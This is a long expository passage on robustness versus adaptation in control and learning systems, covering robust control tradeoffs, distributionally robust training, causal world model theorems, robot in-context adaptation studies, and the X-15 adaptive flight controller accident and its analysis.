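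The general rule is the internal model principle. As Sontag describes it in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, a system that removes the effect of every signal in some class must contain a subsystem that can generate all the signals in that class. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the best-known version in the mid-1970s, for linear systems. They required the controller to keep removing the disturbance after arbitrary changes to the system it controls, though not to the controller itself. Some such condition is necessary because, as Sontag points out, a device whose output is always zero removes every disturbance without containing a model of anything. He regards the principle as a general pattern for many theorems, each with its own technical assumptions.

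So the designers have to know a disturbance's type, though not its size. They also need an environment that fits the theorem. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) examines a version in which the environment runs by itself and the controller can't influence it. The paper shows that a successful controller eventually behaves like a self-running system too. The controller can be interpreted as tracking the environment, but in a simple way that makes no real use of new observations. In the example, S stays at 50 without receiving any further errors.

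Living cells regulate themselves in a similar way. Bacteria that swim towards or away from chemicals return to their normal activity under any constant stimulus. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations* attributes this to a molecule whose concentration follows the accumulated error. *Universal structures for adaptation in biochemical reaction networks* describes the adapting signal in such systems as a "memory trace" of past conditions.

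That description also fits S, which records past errors. The integral controller is a rule with memory rather than a fixed rule, and it corrects itself from the first error onwards. Engineers call the design fixed because the weights 0.3 and 0.2 never change. The most successful "fixed" design in engineering is therefore good evidence that a system can cope with some surprises without a parameter update, but poor evidence against adaptation in the broad sense.

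### What robustness costs in normal conditions

The integral controller does worse than the simpler rule when there is no lasting disturbance to remove. Under purely random noise, its mean squared error is 23 percent higher. It magnifies a disturbance with an eleven-step cycle by a factor of 1.73, compared with 1.19 for the simpler rule. Because its gain is higher, the small-gain condition allows less deviation from the nominal model, about 0.58 instead of 0.8.

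Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, studied this tradeoff for two standard kinds of controller. Linear-quadratic-Gaussian control minimises the average cost under random noise, but a tiny change in the system can destabilise it. H-infinity control minimises the damage from the worst disturbance of a given size, but often performs much worse under ordinary noise. The team designed controllers between these extremes by assuming that part of the disturbance is random and that an adversary chooses the rest within a set limit.

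A number γ sets how cautious such a controller is, and lower values make it more cautious. For controllers that can observe the whole state of the system, Lee and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on the performance lost in normal conditions. Both bounds grow in proportion to 1/γ⁴, so halving γ multiplies them by 16. The loss is small if the controller can push the system effectively in every direction, and large if disturbances can easily drive some part of the system even while the ordinary controller is running.

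A robust design gives up some everyday performance in exchange for protection against bad events. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often those events occur and how much damage they do, and nobody has good figures on either for an event no one has thought of.

### Training for the worst case

Machine learning has a close counterpart in distributionally robust optimisation. Ordinary training chooses the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss on the training distribution. The robust version, as Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts*, set it out, takes a set U of distributions around that one and solves

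minimise over θ: the largest average loss(θ) under any distribution Q in U

Suppose electricity demand is 100 on a normal day and 60 on a shutdown day, and 5 percent of the training days are shutdowns. The forecaster can't tell in advance which kind of day it will be, so it must forecast the same number for every day. Under squared loss, the best number depends on the share of shutdown days in the training data.

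| Shares of shutdown days in the set | Best forecast | Miss on a normal day | Miss on a shutdown day | Mean squared error if the share stays at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% only | 98 | 2 | 38 | 76 |
| 0 to 20% | 92 | 8 | 32 | 112 |
| 0 to 100% | 80 | 20 | 20 | 400 |

A larger set gives more protection on shutdown days but makes forecasts worse in ordinary times. Singh and colleagues warn that too large a set makes the model too pessimistic for likely conditions.

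The more serious limit for unmodelled events is that, in the version Singh and colleagues use, anything with zero probability in training must also have zero probability under every Q. The set can include distributions in which rare shutdowns are common, but only if the training data contained some shutdowns. If the data contained only normal days, the forecast would be 100 however large the set was. A related method, adversarial training, lets the training examples move a limited distance, so it covers new cases that are close to old ones.

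*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) gives a guarantee with a similar limit. It shows how to learn a single predictor that supports near-optimal decisions across a class of input distributions. But the designers have to specify the class in advance, and each distribution in it only reweights the original inputs.

Engineers who train robots in simulation can add cases that no data set contains. In domain randomisation, the program draws new values for friction, mass, motor delay or lighting before each practice run. The policy learns to do well across these runs, and the engineers then freeze its weights and install it in a real robot. They hope that real conditions will resemble another variation of the simulation.

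Domain randomisation usually optimises average performance rather than the worst case, so a setting that comes up once in a thousand runs has little influence on the policy. If the simulator cannot represent a broken leg, random sampling will never produce one. A policy without memory has to use the same compromise at every level of friction, while one with memory may be able to infer the friction from its first few steps, which is already a form of adaptation with frozen weights.

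### Predictors that rely on causes

Another approach is to use only relationships that are likely to hold after a shift. Suppose temperature affects electricity demand, demand affects the wholesale price, and households pay a fixed tariff, so the wholesale price does not affect their demand. In the training data, the price may predict demand better than temperature. If the government then caps the wholesale price, a predictor that relies on the price fails, while one that relies on temperature works as well as before.

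Statisticians call an outside change of this kind an intervention. Singh and colleagues cite a theorem that, for squared loss and arbitrary interventions on the inputs, the predictor with the lowest worst-case loss is the average outcome given its direct causes. This guarantee holds for interventions of any size, but it requires that the mechanism linking causes to outcome stay the same. The price cap meets that condition, but the French lockdown, which was mostly concept shift, did not.

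Even where the condition holds, a user may not need protection against unlimited interventions. The patients in a small rural hospital may be older than those in a city hospital, but not arbitrarily older. Singh and colleagues therefore propose sets of interventions, each limited in size. An expert names the variables that might shift, and a separate limit determines how far they can shift.

### What surviving many shifts requires

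Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that a system without any causal knowledge can't survive a broad enough class of shifts.

In this setting, an agent observes part of its environment, makes one decision, and receives a reward that depends on the decision and the environment. A causal model of the environment is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each effect given its causes. A shift either changes the value of a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, or picks one of several such changes at random. The agent's regret is how much less reward it receives than the best possible policy would after the shift.

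Suppose an agent's regret is at most δ under every shift of this kind to any of the variables. For almost all tasks in which the best policy depends on the environment, an outsider can work out an approximate causal model from the agent's choices alone. The model includes everything that directly or indirectly influences the reward. It has no errors when δ is zero, and for small δ its errors grow in proportion to δ.

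The proof involves finding when the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent has to guess whether it is raining without looking outside, and gets one point for a correct guess. An experimenter announces that a machine will make it rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is p, the total chance is now q + (1 − q)p, and the best guess changes from "dry" to "rain" when this passes one half. If the agent switches at q = 0.375, p must be 0.2. A slightly worse agent might switch at q = 0.4. It would lose at most 0.04 points on average, and the experimenter would infer that p is about 0.17. With more variables, similar tests also show which variables affect which others.

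*summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the intuition. To keep the reward high whatever happens, the agent must account for the direct causes of the reward, then the causes of those causes, and so on.

The original theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends it to agents whose actions do affect the environment, such as a robot that moves objects around a factory.

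Richens and Everitt also proved a converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find a low-regret policy for any of these shifts without retraining. This seems to be what defenders of fixed designs need, but the theorems assume that the agent is told which shift has occurred. In the rain example, the experimenter announces q. In Richens and Everitt's own example, a doctor moves to a ward knowing that the patients there have received a certain treatment.

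That assumption strengthens the claim of necessity, because coping with an announced shift is easier than coping with an unannounced one, so any knowledge needed for the first is also needed for the second. It weakens the claim of sufficiency, because even an agent with a perfect causal model has to infer from its observations that someone has switched on the rain machine. That inference takes memory, and the observations are sometimes inconclusive. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) handles unannounced shifts by having the agent maintain beliefs about both the current state and which version of the environment it is in. The agent updates these beliefs with each observation, so this too is a rule with memory, and it can cover only the versions that the model represents.

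Obtaining the causal model is itself a problem. Richens and Everitt stress that the training data often can't reveal which variable causes which without experiments or further assumptions.

Even a highly capable agent may know little about rare events. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents that can achieve long sequences of goals in an environment whose rules never change. If an agent handles sequences of up to n goals with a failure rate of at most δ relative to the best possible agent, an outsider can recover the probability P of any transition with an error of at most

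√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this limit is about 0.07 for a transition that happens half the time and about 0.015 for one that happens 1 percent of the time. In the rare case, the permitted error is larger than the probability itself. Richens and colleagues note that there can be rare transitions such an agent never had to learn.

### Where the guarantee ends

Critics of fixed designs object that each of these guarantees covers only a stated set of deviations, which the designers drew up without the unmodelled event in mind. The small-gain guarantee can have a sharp limit. For linear systems that do not change over time, *Network Effects on Robustness of Dynamic Systems* (2019) cites a theorem that if the small-gain condition fails, at least one deviation in the allowed set makes the loop unstable.

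The objection doesn't apply to every unlisted event, because some have effects within the range the designers planned for. If they planned for the sea to rise by up to five metres, for example, the design covers a smaller rise caused by an earthquake, even if they never considered earthquakes. The designers do need a trustworthy limit on the effect. Physics often supplies one for a machine, since a motor has a maximum force and a load has a maximum weight. For electricity demand in a pandemic, the only certain limits are zero and the capacity of the grid, which are too far apart to be useful.

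Defenders of fixed designs also reply that adaptive systems have limits too. *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (Chen, Ghai and colleagues, 2021) describes an adaptive controller for a system with d dimensions whose behaviour is unknown and only roughly linear. The controller applies large test pushes in each direction, estimates how the system responds, then uses a constant gain based on those estimates. If the state later grows beyond what the assumed level of disturbance can explain, the controller raises that level and repeats the tests.

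The proof requires the deviation from linear behaviour to be at most 1/(12√d) of the size of the past states, where d is the number of dimensions. With four dimensions, that is about 4 percent. The designers must also know an upper limit on how strongly the system responds to its own state and to the controls, and a lower limit on the effect of the controls, which must reach every dimension. Even when these conditions hold, the guaranteed bound on how much the loop magnifies a disturbance grows exponentially with d. Chen and colleagues point out that part of this growth is unavoidable. They also note that critics in the 1980s had found earlier adaptive controllers fragile when the real system contained dynamics missing from the model.

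Adaptation does help here. The controller works without knowing the size of the disturbance, and it covers systems that respond to the controls in opposite directions, which no constant gain could do. But it tolerates only a little nonlinear behaviour, and its test pushes can drive the state far from its target. The proof also assumes that the linear part of the system never changes. If the controls reverse their effect during operation, neither the adaptive controller's guarantee nor the integral controller's applies.

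## The view that a system can adapt with frozen weights

The integral controller corrects itself through one stored number, its running sum of errors, while its weights never change. A neural network with frozen weights can store much more about what it has just observed, and some researchers conclude that it can recover from a surprise without any parameter update. They agree with critics of fixed designs that a system has to correct itself after the event, but they hold that it can do so in memory, using a learning rule it acquired in training. Researchers call this kind of training meta-learning and call the resulting behaviour in-context adaptation. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader move in this direction, in which memories, skill libraries and interaction protocols outside the network hold abilities that were once almost entirely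 in the weights.

### Training a network to learn

Take the earlier controller that did not know whether its push had a positive or a negative effect. A program could train a network for that job in four steps:

1. It picks the sign b at random and does not reveal it.
2. It lets the network control the system for twenty steps, with a memory that carries information from each step to the next.
3. It scores the run by the total deviation from the target.
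4. It adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score, clears the memory and starts again with a new b.

Training favours weights that make the network use its first push to test b and remember the result, because a network that does this scores well. Nobody programs the test push. After the weights are frozen, the network still tests b at the start of every run.

The score has to cover the whole run because a test push may increase the deviation at first. A network scored only on its next step would not learn to make one.

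The system must also learn to do more with its history than copy the latest action. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a robot arm policy that receives a record of its recent observations and actions. If the record always covers the last few moments, the policy can learn to just repeat its latest action, which fails when that action was ambiguous or unusual. The remedy was to supply pieces from random points in the episode, so that copying no longer worked.

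Meta-learning can even make unlabelled data useful. *Adapting on the fly to test time distribution shift* (Zhang, 2020) gives the example of a handwritten character that could be a 2 with a loop or a double-storey "a". A model that sees only this character should guess 2 if loops were common among the 2s in its training data. But if the same person's other 2s have no loops, "a" becomes more likely, even without labels. Zhang's method trains on batches of writing from one user at a time, so training simulates adjusting to a new user. Some versions update parameters in use, while others pass a summary of the batch to a frozen model. The method is consistent with the impossibility theorems for domain adaptation because it makes an extra assumption, that the link between a new user's style and the right labels resembles the links found among the training users.

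### Three surfaces and a fourth

Suppose a two-legged robot trains on three surfaces, with 60 percent of runs on concrete, 30 percent on wet grass and 10 percent on ice. The chance of slipping at any step is 10 percent on concrete, 50 percent on wet grass and 90 percent on ice. The robot can't see the surface, but it can feel a slip.

Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability of each surface by the probability of the new observation on that surface, then rescales the results to add up to one. After one slip, the products are 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Dividing each by their sum, 0.30, gives new probabilities of 20, 50 and 30 percent.

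| Observed so far | Concrete | Wet grass | Ice | Chance that the next step slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| One slip | 20% | 50% | 30% | 54% |
| Two slips | 3.7% | 46.3% | 50% | 68.5% |
| Three slips | 0.5% | 33.8% | 65.7% | 76.1% |

A network can learn to produce the last column without being given a list of surfaces or Bayes' rule. Among all training runs that begin with a slip, 54 percent have a slip at the next step. So 54 percent is the forecast with the lowest average squared error after one slip, and training pushes the network towards it. Training works the same way for every other history that occurs in it. Real networks only approximate these forecasts because their memory and training are limited.

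Now suppose the robot loses the rubber pad from its left foot, so it slips on every left step and never on a right one. No training run included this fault, so its prior probability was zero, and Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. After ten steps, the rule gives wet grass a probability of 98.6 percent, because half the steps were slips. The predicted chance of a slip on the next step is about 50 percent, although slips and grips alternate perfectly. More steps in this pattern raise the probability of wet grass further.

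If one training run in a thousand had included the missing pad, the same ten steps would have raised its probability from 0.1 to 77 percent, and twenty steps would have raised it above 99.9 percent. Very rare cases can therefore matter a great deal, provided they occur in training and the network learns from them.

A zero prior does not always lead to failure. On gravel where 70 percent of steps slip, the probabilities eventually settle on wet grass here too. The forecast slip rate is then off by 20 percentage points, but a gait suited to wet grass may still work on gravel.

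The calculation also does not settle what a network does with every new event. Wet grass occasionally produces slip, grip, slip, grip by chance, so training determines the best forecast for that record. But some events produce records that none of the training environments could. Training determines no best forecast for those, so the network's response depends on how it happens to generalise, and could be better or worse than the nearest familiar response.

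### Estimating hidden conditions from half a second of walking

*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) gave an early practical demonstration by introducing rapid motor adaptation for the A1, a four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kg. The robot walked without a camera and sensed only its joints, its tilt and whether its feet touched the ground.

Training had two phases, both in simulation. In the first, the walking policy received 17 values that a real robot can't measure directly, including the payload, the strength of each motor and the friction of the ground. An encoder compressed these into eight numbers. The policy and the encoder learned together, by trial and error, which eight numbers helped most with walking.

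In the second phase, Kumar and colleagues trained a separate module to estimate the eight numbers from the last half-second of movement. The module can do this because the difference between a joint's commanded and actual movement depends on the hidden conditions. For training data, they had the simulated robot walk using the module's own estimates, which were poor at first, so the module learned from stumbles as well as good walking. On the real robot, the module updates its estimate ten times a second and the policy acts a hundred times a second, both with frozen weights.

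They then tested several controllers in simulation, over conditions slightly wider than those in training and changing more often.

| Controller | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Walking policy without the module | 52.1% |
| Policy that uses direct estimates of the 17 facts | 56.5% |
| Single policy trained to be robust to all the conditions | 62.4% |
| Walking policy with the module | 73.5% |
| Walking policy given the true conditions | 76.2% |

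The module closes almost nine-tenths of the gap between the first controller and the last. But the first controller had learned to depend on an input it no longer received, so comparing the module with it is somewhat unfair to fixed designs. The robust policy is a better comparison, and the module outperforms it by 11 percentage points.

Estimating all 17 facts worked worse than estimating the eight numbers. Kumar and colleagues suggest that some conditions have identical effects on what the robot can sense, so it can't tell them apart. The policy needs only enough information to choose the right movement.

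Some of the real-world tests went well beyond the training conditions. The robot carried 12 kg with a high success rate, although the simulated payloads stopped at 6 kg. It also got down stairs on a hiking trail in 70 percent of trials, although its training included no stairs. Yet Kumar and colleagues list the principle that training should cover what the robot will meet in the real world among the likely reasons for the method's success.

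### Longer memories and unfamiliar bodies

Half a second of movement can be enough to detect a slippery floor but may be too little to work out how to control an unfamiliar body. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one policy on about 100,000 computer-generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. The robots differed in their joints, masses and motor settings, and the policy received no description of the one it controlled. Its memory covered up to about 18 seconds. During training it kept this memory after a fall, so it could use a failed attempt to improve the next one.

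Liu and colleagues tested the policy in simulation on models of ten commercial and research robots that were absent from training. They scored it from 0 to 1 by the distance it covered towards a goal. The policy averaged 0.96 immediately and 0.98 after five seconds of practice, while specialist policies trained on each robot averaged 0.99. A policy that received details of the body but remembered only 64 time steps averaged 0.78. An older type of recurrent network, trained in the same way, scored 0.37, so varied training alone did not produce good adaptation.

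TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles, improved most with practice, with its score rising from 0.87 to 0.96. In a separate simulated test, Liu and colleagues doubled the range of random variation used in training. The robots stayed upright longer when the policy had more time to adapt first.

Liu and colleagues also altered real robots. When they locked one knee of a walking four-legged robot, it tipped forwards, then shifted its weight back and walked on three legs after two or three seconds. After they cut off the lower legs, the robot stepped in place for seven or eight seconds, then moved forwards by swinging its thighs further, though a caption in the paper gives the delay as tens of seconds. A wheeled robot switched to walking when its wheels locked and went back to rolling when they unlocked. Liu and colleagues present these results as demonstrations and do not report how many attempts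 failed.

In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) returned to the two-part design. Their module estimates the range of each joint and the mass of the body, among other quantities, and passes them to a frozen walking policy. It recognised a sudden change in about 0.4 seconds. In simulation, the system outperformed their version of a policy that, like LocoFormer, maps history directly to actions. They also ran ten trials per condition on a real Unitree Go2, a 15.7 kg robot.

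| Change to the robot | Successes with the module | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|
| One leg limited to 30% of its normal range | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| One leg limited to 10% of its normal range | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 2.5 kg payload | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 5 kg payload | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The policy without the module still used the description of an undamaged, unloaded robot. Li and colleagues also claim stable walking with a "fully locked leg", which seems too strong for these figures. All four changes fell within the ranges used in training, and the system still failed in most trials of the most severe restriction.

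The alternative is to tell the policy about the change. *PolyMorph* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy that reads a file describing the robot's links and joints, and ran it on two real four-legged robots set up to walk on four, three or two legs. The policy doesn't have to infer the body's structure from movement, but if a leg breaks during a walk, someone or something has to correct the file.

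### Can it do more than select?

Critics object that such a system can only select or combine responses that training prepared. Li and colleagues' module shows this limitation. It outputs joint ranges, torque limits, neutral positions and body mass, but nothing specific to a bent leg, so it would have to represent one through those quantities, much as the French forecaster had to treat a lockdown as an improbable error. Liu and colleagues' policy has no such list of quantities, but they acknowledge that people designed the space of training robots by hand and that such a space may be hard to design.

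Some evidence supports the critics. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Robots*, review research in which language models benefited from worked examples even when the examples had incorrect labels. Those examples could not have taught the right answers, so they must have helped partly by showing the kind of task. Huang and colleagues also describe a robot system called Show-Harness, which received commands with arbitrary names and no explanation of what they did. It succeeded in one of 20 episodes and worked out only 23.3 percent of the commands.

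Defenders reply that a system trained on some combinations of features can handle many others. If a robot's body varies in 20 independent ways, with five settings for each, there are about 95 trillion possible bodies. A training set of 100,000 would contain roughly one in a billion of them, but a network that learned the effect of each setting separately could still handle many of the rest. In Bayesian terms, a prior that treats the settings as independent gives every combination some probability, including those absent from training. Huang and colleagues also cite experiments in which models inferred mathematical functions they had not been trained on.

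This reply works only if the separate effects combine in a way the network has learned. Low friction and a heavy load may each be manageable alone but cause a fall together. The reply also does not cover anything that is not a combination of the 20 features, such as a rope tied between two legs.

The argument depends heavily on what counts as a part. Any way of walking is a sequence of joint positions, and training will have covered most individual positions. If those are the parts, even a new gait is a combination of familiar ones, and the objection rules out almost nothing. If the parts are whole gaits, walking on three legs may be new. Liu and colleagues count their three-legged robot as outside the training design because no generated robot had three legs. A critic could answer that training varied the joint limits widely, and that a locked knee is a joint with a very narrow limit. Both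 descriptions are accurate, so the demonstration can't settle the argument.

The controller's repertoire sets a firmer limit on what the robot can do. Huang and colleagues point out that context can select or adjust a movement within that repertoire, but a movement outside it requires further motor learning. For example, a robot might correctly infer that it has lost a leg but be unable to hop because its controller never learned how.

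### Tests that could separate the two views

Huang and colleagues propose tests that distinguish three ways a robot might succeed at putting objects in their places. It might choose between two routines it already knows, combine a familiar colour rule with a familiar rule about order, or infer a rule linking size to position when training excluded every rule of that kind. The objects and movements are the same in every test, so a failure on the size rule can't be due to an inability to grasp. Only success on the size rule would show that the robot had learned a new kind of rule from context.

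Researchers also have to show that the memory caused the improvement. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) recommends running the same frozen policy with matching context, mismatched context and none. For repeated attempts, Huang and colleagues define the benefit of memory at attempt n as

benefit = success rate with memory kept − success rate with memory cleared

with everything else equal, including the number of earlier attempts. Without this comparison, luck can look like learning. A robot with a 30 percent chance of success on each try will succeed at least once in three tries about 66 percent of the time, even if it remembers nothing. In one of Liu and colleagues' demonstrations, a real robot balancing without ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked on its third. That fits their claim that it used the memory of its falls, but a single sequence can't exclude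 luck. Their simulated results are stronger evidence on this point, since they averaged 50,000 episodes for each length of practice.

A direct test of the objection would exclude an entire kind of change from training. Researchers could train the policy on bodies whose joints always move freely, then lock a knee and compare how the robot performs over many trials when its memory is kept and when it is cleared. They would also need to train a specialist policy on the altered body, to check that a robot with a locked knee can walk at all. If memory helped as much as it does with familiar changes, the objection would be much weaker. If the robot moved as it would with the most similar training body, and didn't improve with practice, the critics would have a good case.

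The existing experiments fall short of this. Li and colleagues counted their trials but had trained on both kinds of change. The extra payload on Kumar and colleagues' robot was a more extreme value of a quantity that already varied in training. Liu and colleagues' demonstration with cut-off legs comes closer to a new kind of change, but they did not repeat it with the memory cleared. Even a well-controlled test would have to use changes that researchers had thought of, and success on several of them would be only indirect evidence about an event nobody had thought of.

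## The view that a system should stop and hand over

Many engineers who build safety-critical systems hold that a system should detect when it faces conditions its model doesn't cover, limit what it does, and pass the decision to a person or to a fallback, a simple, separately checked mode that takes over when the main system is unreliable. They are cautious because a system may fail several times while it adapts, which is acceptable for a laboratory robot learning to walk on three legs but not for an airliner.

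Supporters of this view argue mainly that adaptation is least trustworthy when the event is unmodelled. An adaptive system relies on some assumption about which change in its behaviour will reduce its errors. An integral controller, for example, works only if pushing harder reduces the error, and it becomes unstable when that stops being true. Neural networks that update themselves on unlabelled data can also fail by drifting towards the same answer for every input.

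### The MH-96 and the loss of an X-15

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. It climbed so high that its control surfaces had almost no air to push against, then returned to thick air within minutes. On two of the three aircraft, the pilot selected the control gains. The third had the MH-96, an adaptive controller made by Honeywell.

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the MH-96 worked. When the pilot moved the stick, a simple formula computed how fast the aircraft should turn. The controller compared this with the measured rate of turn, multiplied the difference by a gain, and moved the control surfaces accordingly. It raised the gain until the loop began to oscillate slightly, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a set size. The surfaces have little effect in thin air, so the gain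 could go very high before the loop oscillated, but it had to come down in thick air. The controller could therefore adapt to changes in air density without measuring them.

The design did well for years. It flew 65 times. In a simulator, it kept the aircraft flyable after engineers had changed the aerodynamics so much that a pilot could not control the plane unaided. Pilots rated it above the fixed-gain system for flight outside the atmosphere and for re-entry. In thicker air, they rated the two systems almost the same because the fixed gains already damped the aircraft well enough.

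The method's only sign that the gain was too high was a small oscillation, and NASA found that other things could hide or imitate it. Electrical noise, turbulence and the pilot's commands could all look like oscillation, so the controller cut the gain when it should not have. During re-entry, slack in the mechanical linkages could keep the loop from oscillating until a disturbance took up the slack, and by then the gain was far too high. A large, slow command could also saturate the electronics and mask the oscillation, and the gain then rose further. Pitch and roll used the same tail surfaces, so if pitch took all the available movement, the pilot lost control in roll.

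Major Michael Adams was flying when the accident happened on 15 November 1967. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the sequence in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The B-52 releases the X-15 at 45,000 feet |
| 10:31:07 | Arcing in the motor of an onboard experiment starts an electrical disturbance that lasts until 10:33:53 |
| 10:31:28 | Adams reports computer and instrument malfunction lights |
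| 10:31:40 | He begins a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, banks too far, and the nose starts drifting to the right |
| 10:32:28 | He reports losing the pitch and roll dampers |
| 10:33:05 | He takes direct control of the small rockets that turn the aircraft in thin air |
| 10:34:01 | He reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft comes out of the spin into an upside-down dive |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 starts driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate |
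| 10:34:54 | The aircraft breaks up |

Adams died. Barshi and colleagues trace the start of this sequence to the arcing rather than the controller, and trace the arcing to managers who had not required environmental testing for the experimental equipment. They also blame ground control, which had several signs of trouble but kept telling Adams that he was in good shape. They think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions became clear. But they attribute the break-up to the MH-96, because its rapid oscillations put more load on the structure than the structure could take.

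The entry at 10:33:05 is the most instructive for people who favour handing over. Adams was supposed to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to direct control, and the evidence suggests that he forgot. Barshi and colleagues think that disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillations. The handover was therefore only partial, and the adaptive controller was still connected when the aircraft fell back into thick air. A milder conflict had occurred in 1962, when Neil Armstrong tried to push the nose down while an automatic mode of the MH-96 was holding it up, and the aircraft strayed far from its planned course (Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi, 2025, *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15*).

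### What remains disputed about the accident

Åström's explanation that the logic did not raise the gain fast enough is hard to reconcile with NASA's accounts, which point to too high a gain in the final dive. Both could be partly right about different moments, since electrical noise tended to push the gain down earlier in a flight. The pilot's role is also disputed. The original accident board suspected that Adams was prone to vertigo, but Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected his flying during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres. They put more weight on his workload and on an attitude display with two modes, which he seems to have confused.

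Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, draw a conclusion more favourable to adaptation. They simulated the aircraft with a reconstructed MH-96 and represented the electrical disturbance as an 80 percent loss of effectiveness in one of the two tail surfaces. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading by about 15 degrees, left its planned path near the top of the climb, and went into a spin, much as the real one did. They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that had a conventional controller underneath, limits on how far its adaptive parameters could move, and a correction for surfaces that had reached their maximum deflection. With the same fault, the simulated aircraft completed the flight.

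This simulation can't support Dydek and colleagues' conclusion that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with today's methods. They assumed the 80 percent loss because it could explain the crash, and the new controller's equations already contained a term for lost effectiveness. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin, and it left out the erratic electrical signals and confusing instruments that Adams had to deal with. It shows only that the MH-96 was a poor adaptive controller by modern standards, and that a better one can handle a fault of a kind its designers have allowed for. Dydek and colleagues later refined the design in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010).

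Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, describe the crash as the only fatal one involving an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. This offers limited reassurance, because few crewed vehicles have had such a system. Once digital computers arrived, engineers could use simulation to work out gains for each flight condition in advance, and the aerospace industry mostly did that instead of using adaptive control.

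### A proof of stability that fast dynamics undo

The MH-96 had no proof of stability. By 1980 control theorists could prove that certain adaptive controllers were stable, and they expected the trouble to be over. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) then showed that the proofs gave very little protection in practice.

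Their best-known example is small enough to follow in full. The designer believes that the system obeys dy/dt = −y + 2u, but doesn't trust the numbers 1 and 2. The goal is for the output y to follow a command r in the same way as an ideal response y_m, which obeys dy_m/dt = −3y_m + 3r. The controller applies

u = k_r·r − k_y·y

and adjusts both gains according to the error e = y − y_m:

dk_r/dt = −γ·e·r,  dk_y/dt = γ·e·y

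where γ sets the speed of learning. The perfect gains would be k_r = 1.5 and k_y = 1. To prove stability, define

V = e² + (2/γ)·[(k_r − 1.5)² + (k_y − 1)²]

which adds up how wrong the output and the gains are. Working through the equations gives dV/dt = −6e², which is never positive. So V can't grow, the gains stay bounded, and for any bounded command the error goes to zero.

Suppose the real system also has a short lag of about 0.13 seconds, perhaps in a motor or a sensor, which the designer left out because the main response takes about a second. Any positive k_y is safe in the designer's model, but with the lag, the loop becomes unstable once k_y exceeds about 17.

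A small, steady vibration in the measurement of y is enough to take k_y there. The vibration appears in both e and y, so their product contains its square. This makes k_y rise slowly for as long as the vibration lasts, as k did in Nussbaum's controller. With a constant command, k_r rises with k_y and keeps the average output close to the target, so an operator watching the output would see nothing wrong. When k_y passes 17, the output starts to oscillate and grows without limit.

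The command can cause the same failure if it oscillates at certain frequencies. At about 2.6 cycles per second, the lag delays the output so much that it moves opposite to the push, and the learning rule then adjusts the gains the wrong way.

Rohrs and colleagues use the small-gain theorem to describe the problem. The part of the loop that adjusts the parameters can magnify some signals without limit, so it has infinite gain, and the theorem then covers no deviation from the model, however small. The paper caused years of argument among control theorists, and the journal printed a commentary by Åström alongside it.

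### Limits on how much a controller may learn

Theorists responded by restricting adaptation. One remedy is a dead zone, which stops the adjustment while the error is small. The noise-tolerant version of Nussbaum's controller used one, but a small lasting error remained.

Another safeguard is to bound the parameters. If the designer never lets k_y go above 10, the vibration can't take it to 17. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, proves that a smooth version of such a bound makes an adaptive controller robust to unmodelled dynamics, for linear systems that do not change over time and whose full state the controller can measure. This result took a long time to reach. An MIT thesis, *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, notes that the foundations dated from the early 1980s but that engineers still lacked usable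 figures for how much deviation an adaptive system could tolerate.

Choosing the bound still requires knowing something about what the model left out. If the lag in the example is twice as long, the loop becomes unstable at a k_y of about 9.6, so a bound of 10 no longer protects it. Like a robust fixed design, the bounded controller has a guarantee only for a stated set of deviations.

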